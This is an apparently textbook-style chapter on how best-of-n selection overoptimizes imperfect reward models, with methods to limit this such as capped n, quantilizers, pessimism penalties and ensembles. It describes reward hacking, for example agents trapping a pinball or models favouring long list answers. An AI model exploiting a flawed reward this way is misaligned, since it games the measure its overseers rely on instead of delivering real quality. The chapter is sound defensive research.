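A system's documentation may report n = 16 but leave out other selection steps. If a team runs the eight-agent job five times and keeps the highest-scoring result, it has applied best-of-640 (16 × 8 × 5), or 5.46 nats, though each agent's log would still show best-of-16. The multiplication holds only if the agents work independently and every selection uses the same score. If agents read one another's drafts, later answers come from a different distribution and the formula no longer applies.

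Users also select when they regenerate a reply. Someone who regenerates until satisfied and accepts one reply in five shifts the distribution by a KL divergence of ln 5, or 1.61 nats. This helps when the user can judge the answer, as with the tone of an email. With an unfamiliar medical question, the user may keep the reply that sounds most convincing.

A chat service may already have selected each reply from several samples before the user sees it. According to the textbook, chat products often use techniques related to best-of-n in their "Pro" tiers. Suppose a user picks the best of four replies, each already the best of 16 samples. The total KL divergence from the model's original distribution is 2.47 nats if the user's preferences are unrelated to the reward model's, and 3.17 if they rank answers identically. Because reward models learn from human choices, the two probably agree to some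 extent.

Choosing among prompts, checkpoints (saved versions of a model during training) or settings is a form of selection. Nakano and colleagues chose the sampling temperature and the amount of imitation training for their starting model partly by reward model score. This closed much of the gap they had first seen between imitation and reinforcement learning. The KL divergence from best-of-64 is therefore measured from a model that the reward model score had already helped to choose.

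Choosing a checkpoint applies much less pressure to individual answers than best-of-n does, because the developer makes one choice for all prompts. It can still inflate a benchmark result. Suppose 20 checkpoints each have a true accuracy of 70%, and a developer tests them on 500 questions. If their chance errors were independent, the highest-scoring one would score about 73.8% on average, although it is no better than the others. The errors are partly correlated when every checkpoint answers the same questions, so the actual inflation would be smaller.

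*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes on pairs of answers. The site let a few companies, including Meta, Google and Amazon, test several models privately and publish only their preferred version's score. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. On the usual Elo scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another wins 64% of their comparisons. The researchers also submitted variants to the real site and found that a provider could gain an advantage even with identical or nearly identical models. Some of the gain from testing different models may reflect real differences in quality, but any gain from testing identical models is luck, which a new round of votes would not reproduce.

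## Limiting how strongly the score selects

If a score fails among its highest-ranked answers, a developer can keep the score but select with it less strongly, without retraining the reward model or the language model. Each such method has a setting that controls the strength of selection, and the best value depends on where the score starts to fail.

### Capping n

The simplest limit is a small n. As an example, let the average true quality of answers at percentile u of the proxy score be

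$$q(u) = u - 0.8u^{20}$$

If the score were accurate, quality would equal u. The second term is the amount by which the score overrates answers. It is negligible for the median answer, about 0.10 at the 90th percentile and 0.8 at the very top. Quality therefore rises with the score up to the 86th percentile, where it reaches 0.82, and then falls to 0.2. Under best-of-n, where uᵏ averages n/(n+k), this gives

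$$Q(n) = \frac{n}{n+1} - \frac{0.8\,n}{n+20}$$

| n | Average true quality |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.462 |
| 2 | 0.594 |
| 3 | 0.646 |
| 5 | 0.673 |
| 10 | 0.642 |
| 16 | 0.586 |
| 36 | 0.459 |
| 64 | 0.375 |

The best cap is n = 5, and from n = 36 best-of-n is worse than a single sample. Any n from 3 to 10 gives at least 95% of the maximum, so the cap doesn't have to be exact. Setting it far too high is worse than setting it too low. Best-of-2 falls 12% short of the maximum, while best-of-64 falls 44% short and uses 32 times as much computation as best-of-2.

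Aouad and colleagues propose basing the limit on the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, but their rule doesn't determine a specific n, so choosing one still requires measurements.

### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n draws n answers but doesn't always return the top one. It picks answer i at random with probability

$$\frac{e^{\lambda r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\lambda r_j}}$$

where r is the proxy score. At λ = 0 every candidate has the same chance, and as λ grows the method turns into ordinary best-of-n. The four invented answers about sunlight, where the score ranked a wrong answer (C) above the best one (B), show the effect.

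| λ | Chance of returning B (quality 9) | Chance of returning C (quality 2) | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 4.75 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 40% | 5.07 |
| 1 | 32% | 53% | 4.83 |
| 3 | 18% | 81% | 3.31 |
| No limit | 0% | 100% | 2.00 |

A small λ beats both extremes because the score is accurate for the other answers. But the gain over a random pick is small, and C is still the most likely result.

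Soft best-of-n has two settings, n and λ, and a good λ depends on the scale of the score. If a new reward model produces scores twice as large, the same λ makes selection twice as sharp. Ordinary best-of-n doesn't have this problem because it uses only the ranking. Khalaf and colleagues avoid the problem by converting scores to percentiles first.

### Best-of-Poisson

Khalaf and colleagues also propose best-of-Poisson, which has a single setting, μ.

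1. Draw a random whole number n′ from a Poisson distribution with average μ.
2. Sample n′ + 1 answers, so that there is always at least one.
3. Return the answer with the highest proxy score.

The distribution of the winner follows in a few lines. The guaranteed answer lies below percentile u with probability u. The n′ extra answers all lie below u with probability uⁿ′, and the average of that over the Poisson distribution is e^(−μ(1−u)). Multiplying the two and differentiating gives the winner's density,

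$$(1 + \mu u)\,e^{-\mu(1-u)}$$

Best-of-Poisson sampling is close to an exponential tilt of the percentile. When both give the same average percentile, their KL divergences differ by at most 0.007 nats. Computing the tilt directly would require summing over all possible continuations of a text, while best-of-Poisson needs only samples. It also allows a fractional average number of answers per question, such as 1.5.

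The tilt is ideal only for raising the proxy score, so being close to it is no advantage if the score is wrong about the highest-scoring answers. In the running example, best-of-Poisson peaks at a quality of 0.660, with an average of 6.2 answers. Soft best-of-n with a very large n approaches the tilt, which peaks at 0.657. Best-of-5 reaches 0.673. These differences are small, and a different flaw in the score could reverse the order, so the choice of method matters less than tuning whichever one is used.

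### HedgeTune

HedgeTune is the procedure of Khalaf and colleagues for finding the hacking threshold, the setting beyond which true quality falls.

1. Collect a set of answers with both a proxy score and a measure of true quality.
2. Replace each proxy score with its percentile in the set.
3. Estimate how a small increase in the setting would change average true quality.
4. Adjust the setting until that change is zero. For best-of-n, round to the nearest whole number.

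For best-of-n, the condition in step 4 is

$$\int_0^1 q(u)\,(1 + n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0$$

The factor 1 + n ln u is negative for low percentiles, which lose probability when n rises, and positive for high ones, which gain it. For a single power uᵏ, the integral equals k/(n+k)². In the running example the condition is therefore

$$\frac{1}{(n+1)^2} - \frac{16}{(n+20)^2} = 0$$

Taking square roots gives n + 20 = 4(n + 1), so n = 16/3, or 5.33, which rounds to 5. Best-of-5 has an average quality of 0.6733 and best-of-6 has 0.6725.

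In soft best-of-n, favouring high scores more strongly stops improving quality when the covariance between quality and score percentile, with candidates weighted by their chances of selection, averages zero over many batches. At that point, higher-scoring candidates are no longer better on average under that weighting.

The equation holds wherever the curve is flat, including at the bottom of a dip. Khalaf and colleagues rely on their single-turning-point theorem, but it is not true in general and, as they acknowledge, doesn't cover soft best-of-n. A developer should therefore compare quality at the solution with quality at smaller and larger settings. In a toy problem with known quality, HedgeTune found the exact peak for best-of-n and best-of-Poisson, but the usual estimates for soft best-of-n were numerically unstable.

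### Experiments with softer selection

Khalaf and colleagues tested the three selection methods on 1,000 prompts, with 12,600 answers to each from Pythia-1.4B. A reward model trained on human preferences served as the gold reward. They trained much smaller proxies, with 44 million parameters, on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 or 80,000 pairs labeled by the gold model. In half of the conditions, they flipped the labels on 25% of the pairs to imitate disagreement among human annotators. They trained each proxy with four random seeds and scored all the answers to 800 prompts.

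In some runs the gold score rose and then fell as n grew, more clearly with noisy labels and with less training data. In those runs, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ reached the same peak as the other two methods, and its gold score then stayed almost flat. In other runs the gold score fell from the start, so the best setting was no selection at all (n = 1 or λ = 0). In some runs with noisy labels it fell or stayed flat at first and rose only at large n, so a procedure that stops at the first decline could miss the later rise.

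The researchers chose the best settings using the gold scores of the same answers they were selecting among. The experiment therefore shows that good settings existed, but not that a setting tuned on one group of prompts works on another.

They also measured the benefit in a synthetic test with 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, defining reward as the chance that the selected summary beats a random one by at least 10% in true reward. When the proxy and the true reward disagreed on only the top 5% of summaries, soft best-of-n with the best λ achieved a reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n from about n = 50. This comparison holds n fixed. In the running example, the best tilt reaches 0.657 against 0.375 for best-of-64, but lowering n to 5 does slightly better than the tilt with far fewer samples. Softening is most useful when something else fixes n, for example when a system has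 already drawn 64 answers.

Results with robots were similarly modest. Khattar and colleagues applied soft selection to 75 candidate movements at a time, using a verifier whose simulator contained errors. Without a verifier, the robot completed 43.8% of episodes safely. Some soft selection settings raised that by 8 to 9 percentage points, but very soft selection lost most of the gain. No single setting was best for both safe completions and violations under every kind of simulator error, so a developer who doesn't know which error is present can't pick the best one.

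### Quantilizers

A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of possible actions, ranked by score. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the idea as an alternative to agents that maximize a score. MIRI's announcement *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a maximizer that must win money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, so it rarely does anything bizarre. A language model's base distribution can fill this role, so a 0.1-quantilizer returns a random answer from the top 10% by proxy score.

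The method comes with a bound on harm that the score misses.

1. A q-quantilizer multiplies the probability of each answer in the top fraction by 1/q and gives all others probability zero. No answer becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before.
2. Let c(y) be the harm that answer y does, on any scale where harm is never negative. Nobody needs to know c.
3. Average harm adds up probability times harm over all answers, so it is at most 1/q times the average harm of the base distribution.

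If ordinary answers cause an average harm of 0.02, a 0.1-quantilizer causes at most 0.2 on average and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 2, no matter how the score is flawed.

Taylor also proved that no method with the same guarantee achieves a higher proxy score. If a method made some answer more than 1/q times as likely as the base policy does, and all the harm came from that answer, average harm would exceed the bound. Any method that keeps the bound for every possible kind of harm must therefore respect the same cap on every answer. Under that cap, a method scores highest by giving the top-scoring answers as much probability as the cap allows. A comment in the forum thread *Explained simply quantilizers* restates the theorem as saying that no method does better than quantilizing if the only thing known about the harm is that the base policy keeps it low on average.

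### Quantilizers and best-of-n at the same cap

Best-of-n has the same kind of bound, because it never makes an answer more than n times as likely as the base model does. With q = 1/n, the two methods cap average harm at the same multiple of the base model's. The quantilizer gets a higher proxy score, since its answers average percentile 1 − 1/(2n) instead of n/(n+1). At n = 16, that is the 96.9th percentile instead of the 94.1st. The quantilizer also moves further from the base model, with a KL divergence of ln n instead of ln n − (n−1)/n. The two methods' average true quality in the running example is as follows.

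| n | Best-of-n | Quantilizer with q = 1/n |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.594 | 0.674 |
| 5 | 0.673 | 0.711 |
| 8 | 0.660 | 0.651 |
| 16 | 0.586 | 0.516 |
| 64 | 0.375 | 0.306 |

The quantilizer selects more strongly at the same n, so it does better at small n and worse at large n. Its peak of 0.724, at q of about 0.28, is higher than any other method's in this example. A random pick from the top 28% lands in the overrated region less often than a best-of-5 winner with a similar average score.

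Developers can build a quantilizer for a language model in two ways. If they know the score that marks the top fraction q of answers, a program can sample until an answer exceeds that score, which takes 1/q attempts on average. Otherwise, the program can draw N answers and return a random one of the top k. This still caps how much more likely any answer can become. An answer with base probability p appears N·p times on average, and each copy has at most a 1/k chance of being selected, so the answer becomes at most N/k times as likely.

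This lets the amount of computation and the strength of selection be set separately. In the running example, choosing at random from the top fifth gives a quality of 0.673 with 5 samples and 0.689 with 10. Quality approaches 0.711 as N grows, whereas under ordinary best-of-n it would fall towards 0.2. Sriraman and Block prove a related result for win rate. Penalizing best-of-n for moving away from the base distribution stops performance from falling as N grows, while still matching the best that ordinary best-of-n can achieve. The strictness of the penalty is also adjustable.

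### Where the guarantee is weak

The bound is only as good as the base distribution. If the base model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 samples, a 0.01-quantilizer may give it as often as once in 10.

The bound also weakens when a system selects repeatedly, a problem that MIRI notes in its summary of Taylor's paper. For example, suppose a trading program's base distribution buys or sells with equal probability. If the program quantilizes each trade with q = 0.5 and the score slightly favours selling, it always sells. Each decision only doubles the probability of a sale, but the probability of 20 sales in a row rises from about one in a million to one. Expected harm at most doubles if each trade causes harm separately, but it can grow about a millionfold if the harm comes from the run as a whole. A developer can restore the bound by quantilizing whole sequences of trades, but good sequences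 are much harder to find by sampling.

Quantilizers also have a problem when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results. The base distribution may then carry a large expected harm offset by an equal expected benefit, and a quantilizer can multiply the harm without multiplying the benefit.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, extended the theory to scores that underrate some actions. Let k be the most by which the score overrates the base distribution on average. If it never underrates any action, a quantilizer's true performance is at least

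$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[\text{score}] - \frac{k}{q}$$

If the score may underrate actions by up to c, the guarantee drops by a further c(1 − q)/q, which is 0.9 for q = 0.1 and c = 0.1. If c has no limit, the quantilizer has no guarantee, and imitating the base distribution gives a better one. Underrated actions can cancel out overrated ones in the average, hiding how badly the score overrates some of them. A developer can avoid this by counting only overrated answers when estimating k.

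Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated games where the score rewarded the wrong thing. In one, a car earned reward for moving right, and an agent trained to maximize that reward stayed on the right-hand hill instead of driving to the finish. In another, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward and fell over. In a pinball game, the agent trapped the ball between two bumpers to collect points indefinitely. The quantilizers, which learned to imitate only the highest-scoring human play, did better than the maximizing agents in all three games.

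Quantilizers compared less favourably with plain imitation of the human players. A 0.01-quantilizer clearly beat imitation in the hopping game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only game where the theory offered a guarantee. Carey notes that the trained networks only approximate a true quantilizer. In the hopping game, the 0.01-quantilizer had about 38 of 3,835 recorded games to learn from. Selecting among sampled answers avoids this approximation error, so these results are better evidence about imitation learning than about test-time selection.

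### Does tuning need the thing it replaces?

HedgeTune, like any other way of choosing a cap by experiment, needs answers whose true quality someone has measured. A developer who can measure true quality could select on it directly instead of using the proxy.

Khalaf and colleagues reply that one calibration is enough. A judge or a large reward model rates a sample of answers once, and the proxy, which takes less compute, then selects answers at the tuned setting. This can save many ratings. Calibrating on 20 answers to each of 500 prompts takes 10,000 ratings, while having the judge rate five candidates for each of a million questions takes five million.

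The number of ratings is manageable because quality changes little near its peak. If the quality of individual winners has a standard deviation of 0.25, distinguishing best-of-5 from best-of-10 in the running example takes about 520 prompts per setting, at two standard errors. Distinguishing best-of-5 from best-of-6 would take hundreds of thousands, but choosing the wrong one would barely reduce quality.

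Rare flaws are much harder to rule out. If one answer in 1,000 exploits the score, 100 rated answers will probably include none, but best-of-1,000 will return one 63% of the time. So the safest way to calibrate is to rate the winners at the n the developer plans to use, without extrapolating to a larger n.

Carey's bound can be used to choose a quantilizer's q with less information. If the score is the percentile itself and overrates answers by k on average, true quality is at least 1 − q/2 − k/q. The bound is highest at q = √(2k). In the running example, k is 0.8/21, or 0.038, which gives q = 0.28 and a guaranteed quality of 0.724. No quantilizer does better here, because nearly all the overrating happens in the top 28%.

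The developer only needs to know how much the score overrates ordinary answers, not where it fails. With 100 ratings, the estimate of k would typically be off by about 0.012, which puts q between 0.23 and 0.32, and the quality stays near 0.72 across that range. A flaw that the ratings miss does limited damage, since no answer becomes more than about four times as likely. In practice, the developer usually has to convert the proxy score and the quality rating to the same scale before measuring the gap between them.

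Calibration can also adjust the weights of several signals. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) combines language models and reward models by multiplying their preferences, each raised to its own power, and tunes the powers on a small set of answers with known quality. An unreliable reward model can then get little weight. The combination beat best-of-n with various reward models and improved steadily as the number of samples grew. The tests used mathematics and questions about images, where right answers are easy to check. For advice or essays, the ratings have to come from people or a stronger judge, and if the judge favors long answers as the proxy does, calibration will select too strong a setting.

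### When prompts, models or the score change

A single calibration describes one mixture of prompts. Suppose the score has the flaw in the running example on a share s of prompts and is accurate on the rest. Average quality is then

$$\frac{n}{n+1} - \frac{0.8\,s\,n}{n+20}$$

If the share of flawed prompts, s, is at most one in 16, average quality never falls as n grows, so calibrating on the average leads to choosing the largest n available. With s = 5% and n = 100, average quality is 0.96, but quality on the flawed prompts is 0.32, worse than a single sample. If flawed prompts become more common after launch, for example because a coding assistant attracts users with legal questions, the chosen n becomes too large even for average quality. Calibrating separately for each type of prompt reduces the danger, but it requires ratings for each type and a way to recognize it.

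Updating the model can have the same effect. Suppose a developer tunes the cap to 5 and later trains the model to imitate its own best-of-4 answers under the same score. Best-of-5 from the new model equals best-of-20 from the old one, so quality drops from 0.673 to 0.552. A single sample from the new model has quality 0.667, and the best cap is now 1. The developer therefore has to recalibrate the cap after training with the same score, even if the reward model and the prompts stay the same.

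A setting chosen for one score doesn't carry over to a new one, because the new score has different flaws. This applies even to small changes such as rewording a judge's instructions, which in Zhou's tests affected acceptance rates as much as changing the judge did. A quantilizer's bound of 1/q doesn't depend on the score, so it still holds when the score changes, though not when a change of base model makes harmful answers more common.

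## Making the score cautious about unfamiliar answers

Capping n weakens selection among all answers, including those the score ranks correctly. A developer can instead keep n large and change the score so that answers the reward model may be overrating are less likely to be chosen.

### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

Pessimism is a principle from reinforcement learning on fixed data, where an agent can't test its guesses before acting on them. Applied to best-of-n, it ranks each answer by a deliberately low estimate of its quality:

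$$r_{\text{pess}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\alpha(x,y)$$

Here α is the uncertainty about the score of answer y to prompt x, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To see why the penalty helps, suppose λ is 1 and the score is never wrong by more than α in either direction. Let w be the selected answer and b the best answer in the batch.

1. Since w wins, its penalized score is at least as high as that of b.
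2. The penalized score of w is no higher than its true quality, because the penalty covers any overrating.
3. The penalized score of b is at most 2α(b) below its true quality. The score may underrate b by α(b), and the penalty takes off α(b) again.
4. So the true quality of w is at most 2α(b) below that of b.

If the score of the best answer is uncertain by 0.1, the loss is at most 0.2, even if a thousand other answers may be overrated by 5 points. Under plain best-of-n, one of those answers would be enough to cause a large loss.

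In practice nobody knows α, so each method replaces it with something a program can compute, such as how unusual an answer looks. The proof's assumption may not hold for that substitute. In the invented sunlight example, the reward model overrated a wrong answer because of its length and headings. If the model's training data contained many similar answers, this one would look familiar and get almost no penalty.

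### Measuring unfamiliarity by prediction error

In reinforcement learning, a technique called curiosity gives agents a bonus for reaching situations that a predictor network gets wrong, because a wrong prediction suggests the situation is new. *From Curiosity to Caution*, by Yu, Wu and Block, turns this bonus into a penalty.

1. Run a prompt and an answer through the first few layers of the reward model and keep the resulting vector, T(x, y).
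2. Train a separate, small network P to predict that vector, using answers that the language model itself gave to a set of training questions. This requires no labels.
3. For a new answer, compute the squared distance between P(x, y) and T(x, y). This is α.
4. Return the answer with the highest value of r − λα.

The predictor is accurate on answers like those it trained on and less accurate on others. The researchers tested the method with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the answering model and OASST, a small open reward model, for values of n from 1 to 512. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K questions but also tested it on MATH-500 and on BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks outside mathematics. Each cell in the table gives the highest accuracy at any n, then the accuracy at n = 512, in percent.

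| Score used for selection | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The penalty greatly reduced the decline on GSM8K and BigBench-Hard but didn't eliminate it. The paper reports relative gains on GSM8K of 4.2% over the reward model's peak accuracy and 15.5% over its final accuracy. The second figure compares the penalized score at its best n with the reward model at n = 512. With n = 512 for both, the gain is 9.6 percentage points, or 13%.

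On the two harder sets, selecting the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward model worked best, and beat using the reward model's score with a penalty for unfamiliar answers. The researchers think that on problems much harder than its training data, the reward model mostly responds to superficial signs of quality.

In one of their examples, the reward model ranked a wordy, wrong answer about laundry first among 1,000. The answer lacked the final line that the prompt required, and with the penalty it fell to 996th. The researchers say the missing format probably made it look unfamiliar. On another question, the penalty raised a short, correct answer in the required format from 976th to first. A few lines of code could check for the required line, so some of the gain may be possible without a predictor. The gain may also be smaller on tasks without a fixed format.

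The strength of the penalty mattered little within a broad range. The researchers put the score and penalty on the same scale and varied the penalty's share of the total weight. At n = 512, accuracy on GSM8K was 71.2% with no penalty, 80.2% with a share of 0.6, 81.0% with 0.8 and 79.8% with the penalty alone. A penalty based on predicting the output of a random network, as in some curiosity methods, reached only 74.9% at best, so the reward model's own features seem important.

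The larger predictors had about half the prediction error of the small ones but were no better as detectors. Their peak accuracy was about 80%, compared with 82% to 83% for most of the small ones. A predictor that can reproduce the features of any text cannot distinguish familiar answers from unfamiliar ones.

The researchers also prove, for a simplified case where quality is a linear function of an answer's features, that the penalty's advantage over best-of-n grows at least in proportion to √(log n). The proof relies on strong assumptions, so the experiments are the better guide to real reward models.

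### Pessimistic rejection sampling

The algorithm of Huang and colleagues doesn't estimate uncertainty for individual answers. It limits how much a high score can raise any answer's probability. If p is the base distribution, the target is

$$\pi(y) = p(y)\,\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{r(y) - c}{\beta}\right)$$

where β sets the degree of caution and the cutoff c makes the probabilities add up to 1. Answers below the cutoff are never returned. Above it, the weight rises in a straight line with the score, whereas exponential tilting makes it rise exponentially. The algorithm samples from this target as follows.

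1. Draw N answers and score them.
2. Find the cutoff c at which the weights, max(0, (r − c)/β), average 1 over the N answers.
3. Compute M, the weight that the highest possible score would receive.
4. Go through a batch of N sampled answers in order and accept each with probability equal to its weight divided by M. The experiments reused the answers from step 1.
5. Return the first accepted answer. If there is none, return one more sample.

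Suppose a model gives the four invented answers about sunlight equally often. Their scores are 0.9 for A, 1.9 for B, 2.4 for C and −0.6 for D. With β = 1 the cutoff is 0.4, and the weights are 0.5, 1.5, 2.0 and 0.

| β | Chance of B (quality 9) | Chance of C (quality 2) | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.75 | 36% | 43% | 5.57 |
| 1 | 38% | 50% | 5.25 |
| 0.25 | 25% | 75% | 3.75 |
| 0.125 or less | 0% | 100% | 2.00 |

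With a well-chosen β, this does a little better than soft best-of-n because it drops D completely without concentrating as heavily on C. The best average for soft best-of-n in the same example was about 5.07.

The guarantee rests on a standard inequality. If ε² is the score's average squared error on the base model's answers, then the average error on the answers that a method returns is at most

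$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{p}\!\left[\left(\pi/p\right)^2\right]}\;\cdot\;\varepsilon$$

For best-of-n, the quantity under the root is n²/(2n−1), or about n/2, so the bound grows with √n. The pessimistic algorithm penalizes that quantity directly. If scores lie between 0 and 1, its target never makes an answer more than 1 + 1/β times as likely (11 times for β = 0.1), however large N is. A quantilizer also limits how much more likely an answer can become.

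The full bound on the shortfall from a better policy with coverage coefficient C is, apart from constants, √C·ε + βC + ε²/β. The second term is the loss from too much caution, and the third is the loss from too little. Setting β to ε/√C reduces the total to the order of √C·ε, which is the best that any method can guarantee. With C = 16 and ε = 0.05, this bound is 0.20, compared with 0.34 for best-of-n at its best n, ignoring constants and logarithms. The right β depends on C and ε, which a developer usually doesn't know.

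Huang and colleagues emphasize that this separates the amount of computation from the strength of the penalty. Once N is large enough, drawing more samples can't push quality below the guaranteed level, though quality can still fall if it started above that level.

The experiments compared the pessimistic algorithm at its best β with best-of-8,192, using Phi-3-Mini as the answering model. With the OASST reward model on GSM8K, best-of-n was 5.6% less accurate than a single sample, while the pessimistic algorithm was 0.9% more accurate. The algorithm therefore prevented the damage from a weak score but gained almost nothing from using it. Its average was higher than that of best-of-n in eight of the 12 combinations of task and reward model, but the error margins overlapped in every combination except the one above. The comparison also favours the algorithm, because β was tuned while n was fixed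 at a very large value.

*From Curiosity to Caution* criticizes the algorithm as too conservative because it treats all unusual high-scoring answers alike and seldom beats best-of-n with a well-tuned n. Block co-wrote both papers, so this is partly self-criticism.

### Ensembles of reward models

Before these methods, researchers tried to detect errors by training several reward models and comparing their scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways to combine k scores:

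- the mean;
- the lowest score, which they call worst-case optimization;
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the k scores.

The table applies these to three answers with invented scores from five reward models, with λ = 0.5.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, overrated by one model | 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Good | 1.5, 1.6, 1.6, 1.6, 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
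| Bad, overrated by all models | 2.9, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 |

The mean ranks the first answer above the good one, because one large error outweighs four accurate scores. The other two rules avoid that mistake. None of the three rules helps with the third answer, because the models agree on its score.

Coste and colleagues followed the design of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies. They trained five proxies on the same comparisons with different random seeds and ran best-of-n up to n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats. With accurate labels, all three rules improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over a typical single proxy. When they flipped a quarter of the labels, the improvement was up to about 75%. In this range, the gold score did not decline under the two cautious rules, but it did decline under the mean when labels were noisy.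 These gains added to those from more training data and larger proxies.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion with human preference data. They trained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch and turned each into five reward models. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but two built on different copies chose a different best answer from the same 16 more than half the time.

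This made the choice of members important. In best-of-n on Reddit summaries, the winners beat the starting model's summaries 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared one copy of T5, and 90% with an ensemble built on five different copies. A larger T5 reward model judged these comparisons, but it was trained on the same data and could share the ensembles' errors. PaLM 2, a separate judge, also rated the ensembles above single models, though its ratings on dialogue showed no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble.

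Only differences between a reward model's scores are meaningful, so one model in an ensemble may score every answer to a prompt five points below the others. If the ensemble uses the lowest score, that score always comes from the same model, and the ensemble is no better than that model alone. To prevent this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small training penalty that keeps the scores for each pair of answers centred near zero.

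The errors that all ensemble members share are harder to fix. Eisenstein and colleagues found that after reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about half of a dialogue model's answers were lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data, and summaries became twice as long. Every member rewarded these habits. The researchers did not observe this under best-of-n, which had a much lower KL divergence, but the cause applies to both methods. All members learn from the same comparisons, so they extrapolate in similar ways. Their disagreement is therefore a useful measure of uncertainty when comparing two typical answers, but it is less reliable far from the training data, where overrating is most likely.

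Later work mostly reduced the computation that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave one reward model three output layers and got gold scores similar to those of three separate models. It tested this in reinforcement learning, not best-of-n. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites work that found such output layers less effective against reward hacking than small sets of extra weights trained separately for each member. It also describes averaging the weights of several reward models into one model, which scores each answer in a single pass, and using mixtures of specialized submodels, which generally take more computation per answer.

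### Favouring answers close to the other samples

Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, use the batch itself as the standard of what is normal. They return the answer with the highest value of

$$r(x,y) + \beta\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s(y, y_j)$$

where s measures how similar two answers are in meaning. With β = 0 this is ordinary best-of-n. With a very large β it returns the most central answer, as in the extension of majority voting to free-form text. They call this a proximity regularizer, because it keeps the result close to what the base model usually writes.

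Penalizing KL divergence instead, as reinforcement learning does, brought no improvement in most of their tests. KL divergence counts two wordings of the same answer as entirely different, whereas a comparison of meanings treats them as nearly the same.

The tests used general instructions and two sets of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, with up to 128 answers per prompt from two open models. The three proxies were weak, with rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.40 with the gold reward model. Choosing answers by the combined score outperformed both best-of-n and choosing the most central answer in most settings, as measured by the gold model, but no people rated the answers.

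Jinnai and colleagues chose β using 1,000 prompts, although a later analysis suggested that about 10 would have been enough. The best β ranged from 0.05 to 2 for two of the proxies and was 20 for the third, OASST, on all three datasets. Since 20 was the largest value they tried, a larger one might have worked better. With β = 20, a difference of 0.1 in average similarity counts as much as two points of proxy score.

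Jinnai and colleagues and *From Curiosity to Caution* both note that the number of comparisons grows with the square of n, and the latter calls the method impractical even for moderate n. This is true of similarity measures in general, but the experiments used the cosine similarity of embeddings, which are vectors that represent a text's meaning. With cosine similarity, an answer's average similarity to the batch equals the dot product of its vector with the batch's average vector, so the computation grows only in proportion to n.

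### Weighting several models by their record

The calibrated combination in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, a June 2026 report from Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories, can include the base model (the reference model) and any number of other models. It makes the probability of an answer proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(\sum_i \omega_i\, s_i(x,y)\right)$$

where s is a reward model's score or the logarithm of the probability that a language model gives the answer. The calibrated weights ω can be negative. If the only models are the reference model and one reward model, and the reference model's weight is 1, this is the usual exponential tilt. Fixing that weight and forbidding negative ones is, according to the report, essentially HedgeTune.

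The researchers tested this on multiple-choice science questions with images, using LLaVA-1.5-7B and an artificial reward model whose accuracy they controlled. A random sample from LLaVA was right 63.4% of the time, and its most probable answer 66.1%. With 200 calibration questions, combining the two models generally did better than using either alone. When the reward model was right less than about 40% of the time, roughly the rate of random guessing, calibration gave it a negative weight because its preference then pointed to a wrong answer. A negative weight is risky because, if a better reward model were swapped in, the weight would favor wrong answers until someone recalibrated it.

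On GSM8K, four small language models scored up to 200 answers written by one of them. When Gemma wrote the answers, calibration gave Phi-3.5, the strongest of the four, a weight of 33.9 and Gemma almost none. Even so, accuracy on Gemma's answers stayed below 80%, while a single answer from Phi-3.5 was right 81.5% of the time. When Phi-3.5 wrote the answers, no method improved accuracy much.

### Costs and failures compared

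| Scheme | What it needs | Extra cost per question | Errors it addresses | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-error penalty | Access to the reward model's layers, unlabeled answers for training | Two more passes per answer, each comparable to scoring it | Overrated answers of an unfamiliar kind | Rejects good answers that look unusual, keeps familiar flaws |
| Pessimistic rejection sampling | A suitable β | Almost none beyond best-of-n | Extreme scores on rare answers | Holds back deserved high scores as well |
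| Ensemble with lowest score or variance penalty | Several reward models, ideally with separate pretraining | One score per member for each answer | Errors that differ between members | Misses errors that all members share |
| Similarity to other samples | An embedding model, a few rated prompts | One embedding per answer, plus comparisons | Overrated outliers | Favours common mistakes over rare right answers |
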